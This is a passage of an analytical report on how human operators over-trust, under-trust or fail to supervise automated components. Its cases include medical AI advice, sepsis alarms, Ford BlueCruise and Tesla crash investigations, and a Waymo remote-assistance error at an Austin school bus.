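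Sánchez describes an experiment that made part of this comparison. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This supports the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although advice from a chatbot might affect physicians differently.

The distinction does not affect *m*, but it matters for choosing a remedy. If doctors defer to any confident advice, warning them about AI in particular may not address the cause. A later trial tested warning cues.

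### Planted errors and real error rates

The researchers planted far more errors than a good component would make. Suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test images in the mammography experiment and for half of the cases in the physicians' trial. Error rates this high distort any estimate of total harm. The inexperienced mammogram readers gave wrong ratings on 80% of the images with wrong suggestions, or 24% of all images. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong and the readers behaved the same way, they would make such errors on 1.6% of all images.

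Doctors might not behave the same way in practice as they do in experiments. People who keep seeing errors may become wary, so an experiment full of errors could understate how readily doctors accept a rare one. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, trust in the AI fell from about 4 to 3.3 on a five-point scale after only three examinations. An experiment could also overstate how readily doctors accept errors, because a planted error may be more persuasive than the errors a real component tends to make, and doctors may check less when no patient is at risk.

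*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also gives some support to the warning from Strigini and colleagues that readers may behave differently when cancers are common. Radiologists read a set of images in which cancers were far more common than in a screening programme. Even without AI, they found many more of the cancers than the original screening readers had, and raised many more false alarms. With AI support, their sensitivity fell by 7% and their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose by 28%. An experiment like this measures the AI's effect on readers who are already unusually quick to suspect cancer.

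Large trials in routine care show the combined effect of right and wrong advice. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The system as a whole found more cancers, despite any harm from the AI's wrong outputs. However, the trial does not give a value of *m*, and a different component or way of working could have a worse balance of benefit and harm.

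### Alarms that are mostly false

When a condition is rare, most alarms for it can be false, and users can get into the habit of ignoring them. Suppose 0.5% of hospital patients develop a dangerous infection, and a component detects 90% of these cases but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the other patients. Among 10,000 patients, the alarm sounds for 45 of the 50 who have the infection and about 498 of the 9,950 who do not, so only about 8% of alarms are real.

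A nurse who answers these alarms will find nothing wrong in about 11 of 12 cases. There is an 18% chance that the first 20 alarms a new nurse hears are all false. Ignoring an alarm usually saves time and does no harm, so it can easily become a habit.

The habit is harmful because the alarm still carries a lot of information. A patient with an alarm has an 8% chance of infection, compared with about 1 in 1,900 for a patient without one. Answering every alarm takes 12 checks for each real case, which is worthwhile if finding one case in time prevents enough harm to justify 12 checks. If the nurse cannot tell which alarms are real and answers only 8% of them to match the share that are, they will respond to about 4 of the 45 real ones.

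Better detection would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, since catching all 50 infections would raise it only to 9%. To make half of the alarms real at the same detection rate, the designer would have to cut false alarms from 5% of healthy patients to about 0.45%.

Ignoring alarms is sometimes close to the right response. Sánchez reports an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had adopted to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

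The model was much less useful than the one in the example, even though its 12% is higher than the example's 8%. Its specificity was 83%, which implies that about 7% of the stays involved sepsis. A patient therefore had a 12% chance of sepsis with an alert and about a 5% chance without one. Clinicians who gave these alerts little weight were not making much of a mistake. To judge whether operators are disusing an alarm, an analyst has to compare the risk when it sounds with the risk when it does not. Clinicians can hardly make this comparison themselves, because they see alerts one patient at a time.

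### Doctors who give correct advice too little weight

Operators also discount outputs from systems with no history of false alarms. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history added, with an AI system's probabilities for each disease added, and with both added. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

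The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI system did not have, did improve their accuracy. Open distrust is unlikely to explain why the AI system did not help on average, because only 16% of participants thought it was inaccurate.

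Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Assistance helped radiologists who were unsure but worsened the performance of those who had been confident, often correctly, that the patient did not have the disease. It also helped when the AI system gave a disease a very low probability, and did harm when the probability was intermediate.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists give the AI system's predictions too little weight relative to their own evidence, a pattern the researchers call automation neglect. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants also gave too little weight to an AI system's advice, although it was often more accurate than they were. They received a plain recommendation instead of a probability, so difficulty interpreting percentages does not fully explain the neglect.

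Sánchez reviews a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases using either conventional references alone or the same references plus GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

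### Acceptance and rejection in routine use

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines how acceptance changed over the years in a large US hospital system. The study tracked 117,063 scans for lung clots and the 389 radiologists who signed the reports. Radiologists agreed with the component in 97% of cases when it found no clot and in 84% when it flagged one.

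The people reviewing the flags rejected 30% of them in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped questioning the flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave both explanations open, and agreement rates alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

The right rejection rate depends on how many flags are false. A meta-analysis they cite puts the sensitivity of such tools at 88% and their specificity at 86%. If 15% of scans showed a clot, a tool with those figures would produce 132 true flags and 119 false ones per 1,000 scans, so a 12% rejection rate would be far too low. If the hospital's tool has a much higher specificity, 12% might be about right. An independent panel could settle this by reviewing a sample of accepted and rejected flags from each year.

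Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist hovered the mouse over an alert, as a rough measure of attention. Those who hovered over about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of the flags, while the groups that hovered over 8% and 45% each agreed with 81%. The low-attention group may have been passing over the flags while the high-attention group was examining them closely. A hospital that monitored only rejection rates could not tell these two groups apart.

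### How much experience helps

Experienced readers were usually better at resisting wrong advice in the experiments that tested it. The mammogram and brain-scan results both show this, and in the radiography study, wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 10 points and that of qualified radiographers by 4. The qualified radiographers also gained slightly more from correct feedback, 15 points compared with 13. This suggests they were better at telling right advice from wrong, since a general reluctance to follow advice would have reduced their gain from correct feedback too.

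These groups were small, and the pattern is weaker elsewhere. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no clear relation between radiologists' experience and how often they agreed with the component. Agarwal and colleagues cite a further analysis of their own data in which neither radiologists' characteristics nor their unaided accuracy predicted how much AI assistance helped them. Even the very experienced mammogram readers misrated more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. A hospital therefore cannot rely on seniority to keep *m* low.

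### Why one person makes both errors

It may seem contradictory that doctors accept wrong advice and also give right advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues offer an explanation that allows both. They describe a person's belief after seeing the AI output with this equation:

log of final odds = *b* × log of the AI evidence + *d* × log of the person's own odds

Odds of 1 to 4 mean a 20% chance. The AI evidence is the factor by which the output should multiply the odds. For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the AI evidence includes only what the output adds to what the person already knows. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as *b* greater than *d*, and automation neglect as *b* less than *d*. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it concerns the weight a person gives to the AI output, not whether they accept an error.

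The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI output as independent of their own evidence. Both came largely from the same X-ray, so they were counting much of the same information twice.

An invented example shows how the two mistakes combine. A doctor treats whenever disease seems more likely than not. Taken by itself, the AI output multiplies the odds of disease by 9. The doctor gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5 and *d* = 1), so they multiply the odds by only 3, the square root of 9.

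For the first patient, the doctor's own evidence gives odds of 1 to 4. The component has detected something the doctor could not see, so the full factor of 9 is new information. The correct odds are 9 to 4, a 69% chance of disease, and the doctor should treat. But the doctor arrives at 3 to 4, or 43%, and rejects good advice.

For the second patient, the doctor's own odds are 1 to 2, mainly because of a faint shadow. Because the component has responded to the same shadow, its output should multiply the odds by only 1.5. The correct odds are therefore 3 to 4, or 43%, and the doctor should not treat. The doctor again multiplies by 3, gets 3 to 2, or 60%, and wrongly accepts the advice to treat.

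Agarwal and colleagues show that automation neglect, or giving the machine's advice too little weight, cannot by itself make assistance harmful if the person weighs their own evidence correctly. Such a person adjusts their judgment in the right direction but not far enough. The harm comes from ignoring the overlap between the person's evidence and the machine's.

Existing beliefs can also produce both errors. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists confirmation bias among the ways clinicians may mishandle AI output. A doctor who already thinks a patient is healthy may accept a wrong all-clear without checking it or dismiss a correct warning.

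General advice to trust the component more, or less, reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the doctor in the example gave the output full weight, they would treat the first patient correctly but put the second patient's chance of disease at 82% instead of 43%. If they gave it almost no weight, they would be right about the second patient but even further from treating the first. To get both right, they would need to know when the output reflects something they have not already seen.

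## Failing to supervise a component that seldom fails

A radiologist who reads scans with a component's help decides about every scan, but a supervisor may have nothing to decide for hours, then have seconds to notice that the component has failed and take over. Many drivers now supervise partial driving automation (Level 2), which steers and controls speed but requires them to watch the road and be ready to act. Here the conditional miss rate, *m*, is the chance that the driver fails to step in when the system does not respond to a hazard.

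### Why rare failures make poor supervisors

Bainbridge had pointed out that people cannot watch an uneventful display for long. In the classic experiment on supervising automation, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a simulated flight with three tasks. The volunteers did two by hand while an automatic system did the third, handling engine faults, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. After about 20 minutes, they caught far fewer of the misses if the system's reliability had stayed constant than if it had kept changing. When watching the engine was their only task, they did well in both cases.

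The volunteers were able to see the failures, but the other tasks had drawn their attention away. Researchers call this complacency, which means checking a machine less than its real failure rate warrants. A phone or navigation screen can draw a driver's attention away in the same way.

Rarity also makes hazards harder to see. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites two laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. In one, half of the clips contained a hazard, and viewers reached 80% accuracy with a quarter to half a second of video. In the other, only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and viewers missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious.

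A supervisor of a reliable component also has few chances to learn which situations make it fail. If a driver has seen the car slow for traffic 300 times without a failure, the driver can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 100 times. Even that applies only to the kind of traffic the driver has met, which is nearly always moving.

Finally, drivers need time to take over. Those who have looked away no longer know where other vehicles are or how fast they are moving, and must work this out before they can act. The NTSB describes a simulator study in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision, just as the driver looked up from a display inside the car. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed, but after glances of more than 1.6 seconds they needed 2 seconds and crashed more often. The participants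 were driving manually, so a driver whose hands are off the wheel may need longer.

Making a component more reliable can therefore make accidents more common if the people supervising it pay less attention. Suppose, for illustration, that an early version of a driving system fails to respond to ten hazards in 100,000 miles, and its wary drivers miss 10% of them, which results in one crash. An improved version fails only twice over the same distance, but its drivers have stopped watching and miss 60%, which results in an average of 1.2 crashes. The NTSB cites research that found a similar change in behaviour. Drivers did considerably more unrelated activities with a later system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with an earlier system from the same carmaker.

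### Two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

The NTSB report covers two crashes in early 2024. In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E was running BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, in hands-free mode. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away before impact.

The first crash happened on February 24 at 9:48 p.m. on a lit, straight stretch of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane. Its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, but the NTSB could not establish why the car had stopped. Another motorist changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda and estimated that the Ford hit it 5 to 15 seconds later. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and the crash killed the Honda's driver.

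The Ford driver had bought the car new, had driven it almost 12,000 miles and was following directions to a charging station. The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The Honda had been in the line of sight for about 12 seconds.

The second crash happened on March 3 at 3:16 a.m. in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars and crashed into the barriers. The Ford then hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, where the limit was 45 mph, and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died. One was standing outside and the other was getting out.

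The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08. An image taken by the car's camera two seconds before impact shows the driver facing forward and holding what looks like a phone.

### Why the cars did not brake

BlueCruise uses adaptive cruise control to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. At speeds above 65 mph, the cruise control is designed not to slow down for a stationary vehicle, which Ford defined as one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it made this choice to avoid false alarms. At long range, the sensors can misclassify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily can cause a rear-end crash.

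The reasoning is the same as for medical alarms. If a car passes 10,000 signs and bridges for every stopped vehicle in its lane and misreads one in 1,000 of those signs and bridges, it will brake wrongly ten times for each real emergency. Ford's choice makes sense for comfort and for the traffic behind, but it leaves the driver to handle an event they almost never see.

The cars also had automatic emergency braking, a separate system with no such speed cut-off. It acts only if the combined camera and radar data give a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the recorded data show the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only in the last 0.4 seconds, with a confidence of 0. The driver was in effect the only protection against hitting a stationary car at high speed in the dark, conditions in which Ford said it would not expect the current generation of such systems to brake.

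The owner's manual warned that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system" but did not mention the 65 mph limit. Drivers could hardly learn about the limit from experience, because the cruise control slowed for moving traffic every day. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, has collected complaints from drivers who had to brake hard. The agency says they often described the lack of automatic braking as unexpected. These drivers were paying enough attention to avoid a collision but still misunderstood what the car would do.

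The failures of driver and car were related. Darkness made the stopped vehicles harder for both to detect. Few people expect a stationary car on a fast-moving highway at night, and Ford's engineers had discounted such objects for a similar reason. The car's good record in ordinary traffic may also have encouraged the drivers to look away.

### Which parts of the system are learned

The NTSB describes what BlueCruise's parts do but not how engineers built them. Carmakers commonly use trained neural networks to find vehicles in camera images and to estimate where a driver is looking, so the parts of BlueCruise that do these jobs are probably learned components. People wrote the rules that set the 65 mph cut-off, the confidence threshold and the timer that checks the driver's attention. The crashes are therefore good evidence about supervision but weaker evidence about the errors of learned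 components.

An earlier death gives a clearer example of a perception error. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path.

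The operator behind the wheel was paid to watch for such failures but spent much of the final trip looking at a phone. The NTSB also blamed Uber for failing to oversee its operators properly or guard against their complacency.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to the driver's overreliance on the automation. The contributing factors it listed were the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane.

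In Philadelphia, it blamed impairment by alcohol, which cannabis may have made worse, and distraction, probably by a phone. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on and misuse of the automation. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed management with BlueCruise. The car had a function that could adjust its speed to posted limits, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. Even with the function on, they could set the speed up to 20 mph above the limit.

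Ford stressed instead that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the cruise control worked as Ford had designed it to, and the design depended on a driver who was watching.

The evidence for overreliance is indirect. Drunk and distracted people also hit stopped cars when they drive manually, and nobody can know what these two drivers would have done without BlueCruise. The NTSB inferred overreliance from the drivers' glances, earlier alerts and lack of response, and in Philadelphia it could not establish how familiar the driver was with the system. Several studies of everyday driving that the NTSB cites make the inference more plausible. They found that people handled phones and other devices more,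 and looked away for longer, when partial automation was on.

### The driver monitoring system as an algorithm

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is paying attention. Older systems often measured only force on the steering wheel, which is a poor guide to attention. The first fatal US crash with partial automation happened in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and involved a Tesla. Its Autopilot system was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

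Ford's system uses a camera on top of the steering column. In hands-free mode it works as follows:

1. The software estimates the driver's gaze from the eyes and head and assigns it to a zone, such as the windshield, the instruments or the central screen. Only the windshield counts as attentive.
2. A timer runs while the gaze is in any other zone. It normally goes back to zero as soon as the software detects a look at the windshield of at least 0.2 seconds.
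3. If the timer reaches five seconds, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the car shows only the warning at first and adds the chime three seconds later.
4. If the driver still does not look up, the alerts become more urgent and include a vibration or similar physical signal. Eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

This catches a driver who looks away once for a long time. But a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for the whole trip without setting off an alert. That driver would watch the road only 4% of the time and, at 75 mph, would travel about 530 feet between glances.

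Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has stricter criteria for its top ratings. The car must warn a driver who looks away from the road for more than three seconds at a time. It must also detect repeated shorter glances away that add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks back at the road for two seconds.

### Replaying the San Antonio glances

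The Ford's monitoring module stored the driver's gaze for the last five seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for a total of one second, or no more than 0.4 seconds according to another passage of the NTSB report. Each glance at the road reset Ford's timer, which never exceeded 1.6 seconds in this period. The system recorded the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

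By the first of these glances, it was almost too late to stop. At 74.7 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 to 2 seconds and then brakes as hard as such a car typically can on a dry road needs about 350 to 405 feet to stop. This driver would therefore have had to notice the Honda 3.2 to 3.7 seconds before impact. Noticing it slightly later might still have left time to slow down or steer around it.

Separate data that the car sent to Ford show two earlier alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each came after the driver had looked away from the road continuously for five or eight seconds, depending on where the driver was looking. The NTSB adds these two periods to the last four seconds of off-road glances and concludes that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

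That total seems to cover slightly more than the last 30 seconds. The first long look away from the road ended in an alert 29 seconds before impact, so only its final second falls within that period. In the last 30 seconds, the driver looked away for at least 10 to 13 seconds, according to the records. The actual time may be longer, because the alerts do not capture shorter glances or how quickly the driver looked up.

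The recalculated range starts at Euro NCAP's ten-second threshold, but a warning would also have depended on whether the driver had looked at the road for two seconds and so reset the count. The table applies the accumulation rule to the recorded time the driver spent looking away from the road, and assumes that the driver would have behaved the same way under that rule.

| Last two-second look at the road | If each long look lasted 5 s | If each long look lasted 8 s |
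|---|---|---|
| After the second alert | No warning | No warning |
| Between the two alerts | No warning; the count reaches 9 s | Warning 2.6 s before impact |
| Before both long looks | Warning 8 s before impact | Warning 14 s before impact |

The published data are not enough to determine which row applies. Five seconds is the more likely length if the driver was looking at the central screen both times, because the eight-second wait before Ford's system sounds the chime applies only when the driver is looking at the instruments.

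Euro NCAP's separate three-second rule would have helped more clearly, by producing a warning 10 or 13 seconds before impact instead of 8. But even Ford's alert came when the Honda was still about 880 feet away, more than twice the distance needed to stop. The driver may have looked back at the road in response to the alert without recognising that the Honda was stationary. The NTSB does not describe the driver's glances in the three seconds between the alert and the start of the detailed record, when a proper look could have prevented the crash.

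A longer recording would help answer such questions. The NTSB recommended that regulators require cars with partial automation to record driver alerts and the state of the automation. It also recommended that Ford add warnings for accumulated short glances.

### How a phone passed as attention

In the Philadelphia crash, the driver-monitoring system sounded an alert 26 seconds before impact. For the last five seconds, it classified the driver's gaze as on the windshield and recorded with high confidence that the driver was attentive.

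The camera faces the driver from the top of the steering column. It can measure the direction of the driver's gaze, but it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. A driver who holds a phone there looks in almost the same direction as one who watches the road.

NTSB investigators tested this in a parked Mach-E with a volunteer about the driver's height, positioned to match the image from the crash. The volunteer looked at a phone held upright and then sideways, and both times the software classified the gaze as on the windshield. When the volunteer looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the software correctly classified the gaze as on the instruments.

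The test shows only that the driver could have used a phone this way without an alert. Investigators never got access to the phone, and records of calls and texts do not show whether someone was using an app. Euro NCAP's criteria include detecting a phone held near the top of the wheel, so a system that met them might have detected phone use like this.

A system that detected every phone would still not measure attention completely, because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. According to research the NTSB cites, some drivers see the hazard but fail to act because they expect the car to deal with it. Drivers' beliefs about the system therefore matter as much as where they look.

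### Wrong beliefs and use outside the intended conditions

Ford had evidence of such misunderstandings before it launched BlueCruise. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019 show that some test drivers stopped watching the road or did not respond to warnings to take over. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that, in an early trial using General Motors' rival system, 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter assumed the car could steer itself if it lost the lane markings.

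Ford says it then improved the displays and alerts, and that it has found no sign of confusion among customers since the launch. The early figures therefore do not measure how many BlueCruise owners misunderstand the finished product. But the NTSB cites a survey of owners of three other brands' systems, in which the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the brand.

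Drivers may also switch a system on outside its intended operating conditions. Ford limits hands-free BlueCruise to mapped highways it has approved. The NTSB considers this safer than relying on drivers to follow the manual. But drivers can use the hands-on version on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph.

Both crashes happened on highways that Ford had approved. The Philadelphia work zone also qualified because its narrowed lanes were still wide enough. The car's map gave the old 55 mph limit there. Ford restricted the system by type of road, but the danger came from a stationary vehicle, darkness and high speed. A driver can therefore stay within the permitted conditions and still meet a situation that the system cannot handle.

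### The Tesla Autopilot investigations and recall

Tesla's Autopilot, another partial automation system, has a longer record of such problems. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021 after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. The agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part.

Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023, nearly all of its cars on US roads. In a filing that NHTSA quotes, it conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse." The remedy was a software update that added alerts and checks. Teslarati reports that some of these checks applied when a driver used automatic steering on roads other than highways with entry and exit ramps. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose access to the feature.

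In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation of the defect and opened another into whether the remedy worked. It does not appear to have announced a result by late 2026. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 98.8% of the recalled vehicles as remedied, which means they received the update, but the figure does not measure whether their drivers now watch the road.

Regulators are also examining Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which likewise requires constant supervision. In March 2026, NHTSA escalated an investigation of about 3.2 million vehicles over concerns that FSD may not recognise when glare, dust or something else has degraded its cameras' view. According to NHTSA (2026), in some of the crashes under review FSD did not detect the problem or did not warn the driver in time to react. In these crashes, it had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or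 never detected it. Drivers who wait for a warning before paying attention have no protection against this kind of failure.

Some drivers appear to have stopped supervising altogether. NBC News counted 43 videos that seem to show people asleep in moving Teslas, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (September 2026). The following month, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said they had been asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

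*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more deadly US crashes with one of the systems reportedly on. Such reports do not establish a cause. Carmakers must report a serious crash if partial automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so the driver may have taken over before the crash. In one fatal crash in Texas, the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

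The reports are also unsuitable for comparing carmakers. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the national total, and Ford reported 35. Tesla learns of many crashes from data its cars send automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB. Ford's low count may be partly due to crashes it never heard about.

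### Whether partial automation lowers crash rates

A driver might supervise badly and still be safer overall if the automation prevented enough other crashes. Ford told Jacobs's publication and others that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention." Because that condition makes *m* low by assumption, it leaves the main difficulty out of the comparison.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied crash rates among ordinary drivers. Its 2024 study, which the NTSB describes, compared cars with partial automation to the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking and lane departure warnings. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality, the study found that the cars with partial automation did not have a lower crash rate. The IIHS concluded that partial automation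 is mainly a convenience. Emergency braking and collision warnings do reduce crashes.

The study covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. Newer systems have better sensors, and some monitor the driver's eyes, but they may also steer well enough to encourage more inattention. The result therefore does not apply directly to current hands-free systems.

Comparing cars that have partial automation with cars that don't can also hide a real effect. If owners used the system for 10% of their driving and it halved their crash risk during that time, their overall crash rate would fall by only 5%. If it doubled the risk, the overall rate would rise by 10%. A better study would compare crashes per mile with the system on and off, for the same drivers on similar roads. It would also have to count crashes just after a driver takes over as crashes with the system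 on, because switching it off in the last second does not give the driver time to recover.

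## Giving the component wrong information or commands

An operator can cause an accident by giving the component a wrong answer or instruction, which it then acts on. Here the operator errs first, unlike a supervising driver who fails to step in, and the outcome depends on whether the component detects the mistake.

### Facts, commands and direct control

Suppose a nurse sets up an infusion pump for a patient who weighs 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms. If the nurse enters 154 kilograms, the pump has wrong information, and every dose it calculates from that weight will be 2.2 times the correct dose. If the nurse enters a wrong flow rate, that is a wrong command, and it affects only that infusion. A pump can block a flow rate above a safe maximum, but it cannot easily block the wrong weight, because some patients do weigh 154 kilograms.

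Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks employ people to help the vehicles from a distance. In remote assistance, the person sends advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In teleoperation, the person drives the vehicle.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use such helpers. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's staff can advise its driverless trucks but cannot steer, brake or accelerate them. A truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

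Remote assistance can supply either a fact or a command. A helper may answer a question about the scene, approve a plan the vehicle proposes, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The vehicle can check a suggested path against its own sensors. Waymo's reply to Markey describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

A helper's answer to a vehicle's question is harder to check, because the vehicle often sends a question when its own software cannot answer it. Waymo says that its cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before a helper answers. The answers that still matter are therefore mostly about difficult cases. A helper who misjudges one ordinary street scene in 1,000 may be wrong much more often in these cases.

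### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider, and Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for a bus showing these signals. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this order of events:

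1. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another passenger vehicle passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
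6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

There was no crash. Six vehicles illegally passed the bus that morning, five of them with human drivers. The sixth, the automated car, was the only one that had stopped and requested guidance before passing, and it received a wrong answer.

The NTSB describes these findings as preliminary. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a probable cause, and it has not explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have seen the signals but pressed the wrong button, which would be a slip, or may have misread the image. Ignorance of Texas traffic law is less likely, because the question was about what the bus was doing, not what the law required.

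The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active. A "No" could mean that the agent thought it was another kind of bus, or recognised a school bus but thought its signals were off. With two separate questions, the car could compare each answer with what its own cameras had detected.

Waymo's management of its agents could affect how often they make such errors. The company measures their performance by correctness and handling time, so agents have a reason to be quick as well as accurate. After a mistake, it immediately withdraws the agent's certification and requires retraining, but if the image was small or unclear, another agent could misread it too.

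### The recall and the violations that followed

Waymo's cars had already been passing stopped school buses without any known mistake by a helper. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. A Waymo car approached a stopped bus from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month.

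Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traces the problem to a conflict between staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The software could treat a correctly stopped car as blocking the bus and make it drive on to clear the way.

The existing feature for keeping out of the way began to cause trouble after a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Developers commonly use learned models for such predictions, although the recall report does not specify Waymo's method. The change made the software more likely to treat a car as being in a bus's way. Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions related to this behaviour.

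Waymo installed corrected software in all the affected vehicles between November 5 and November 17, 2025. Cars with the new version no longer prioritize keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The recall report does not mention remote assistance.

The January incident came eight weeks after Waymo finished the update. This time the car stopped and sent a request for help. The NTSB has not explained how the software used the agent's answer, but the order of events suggests that the car moved off because of it. If so, the recall corrected only one of at least two causes of the violations.

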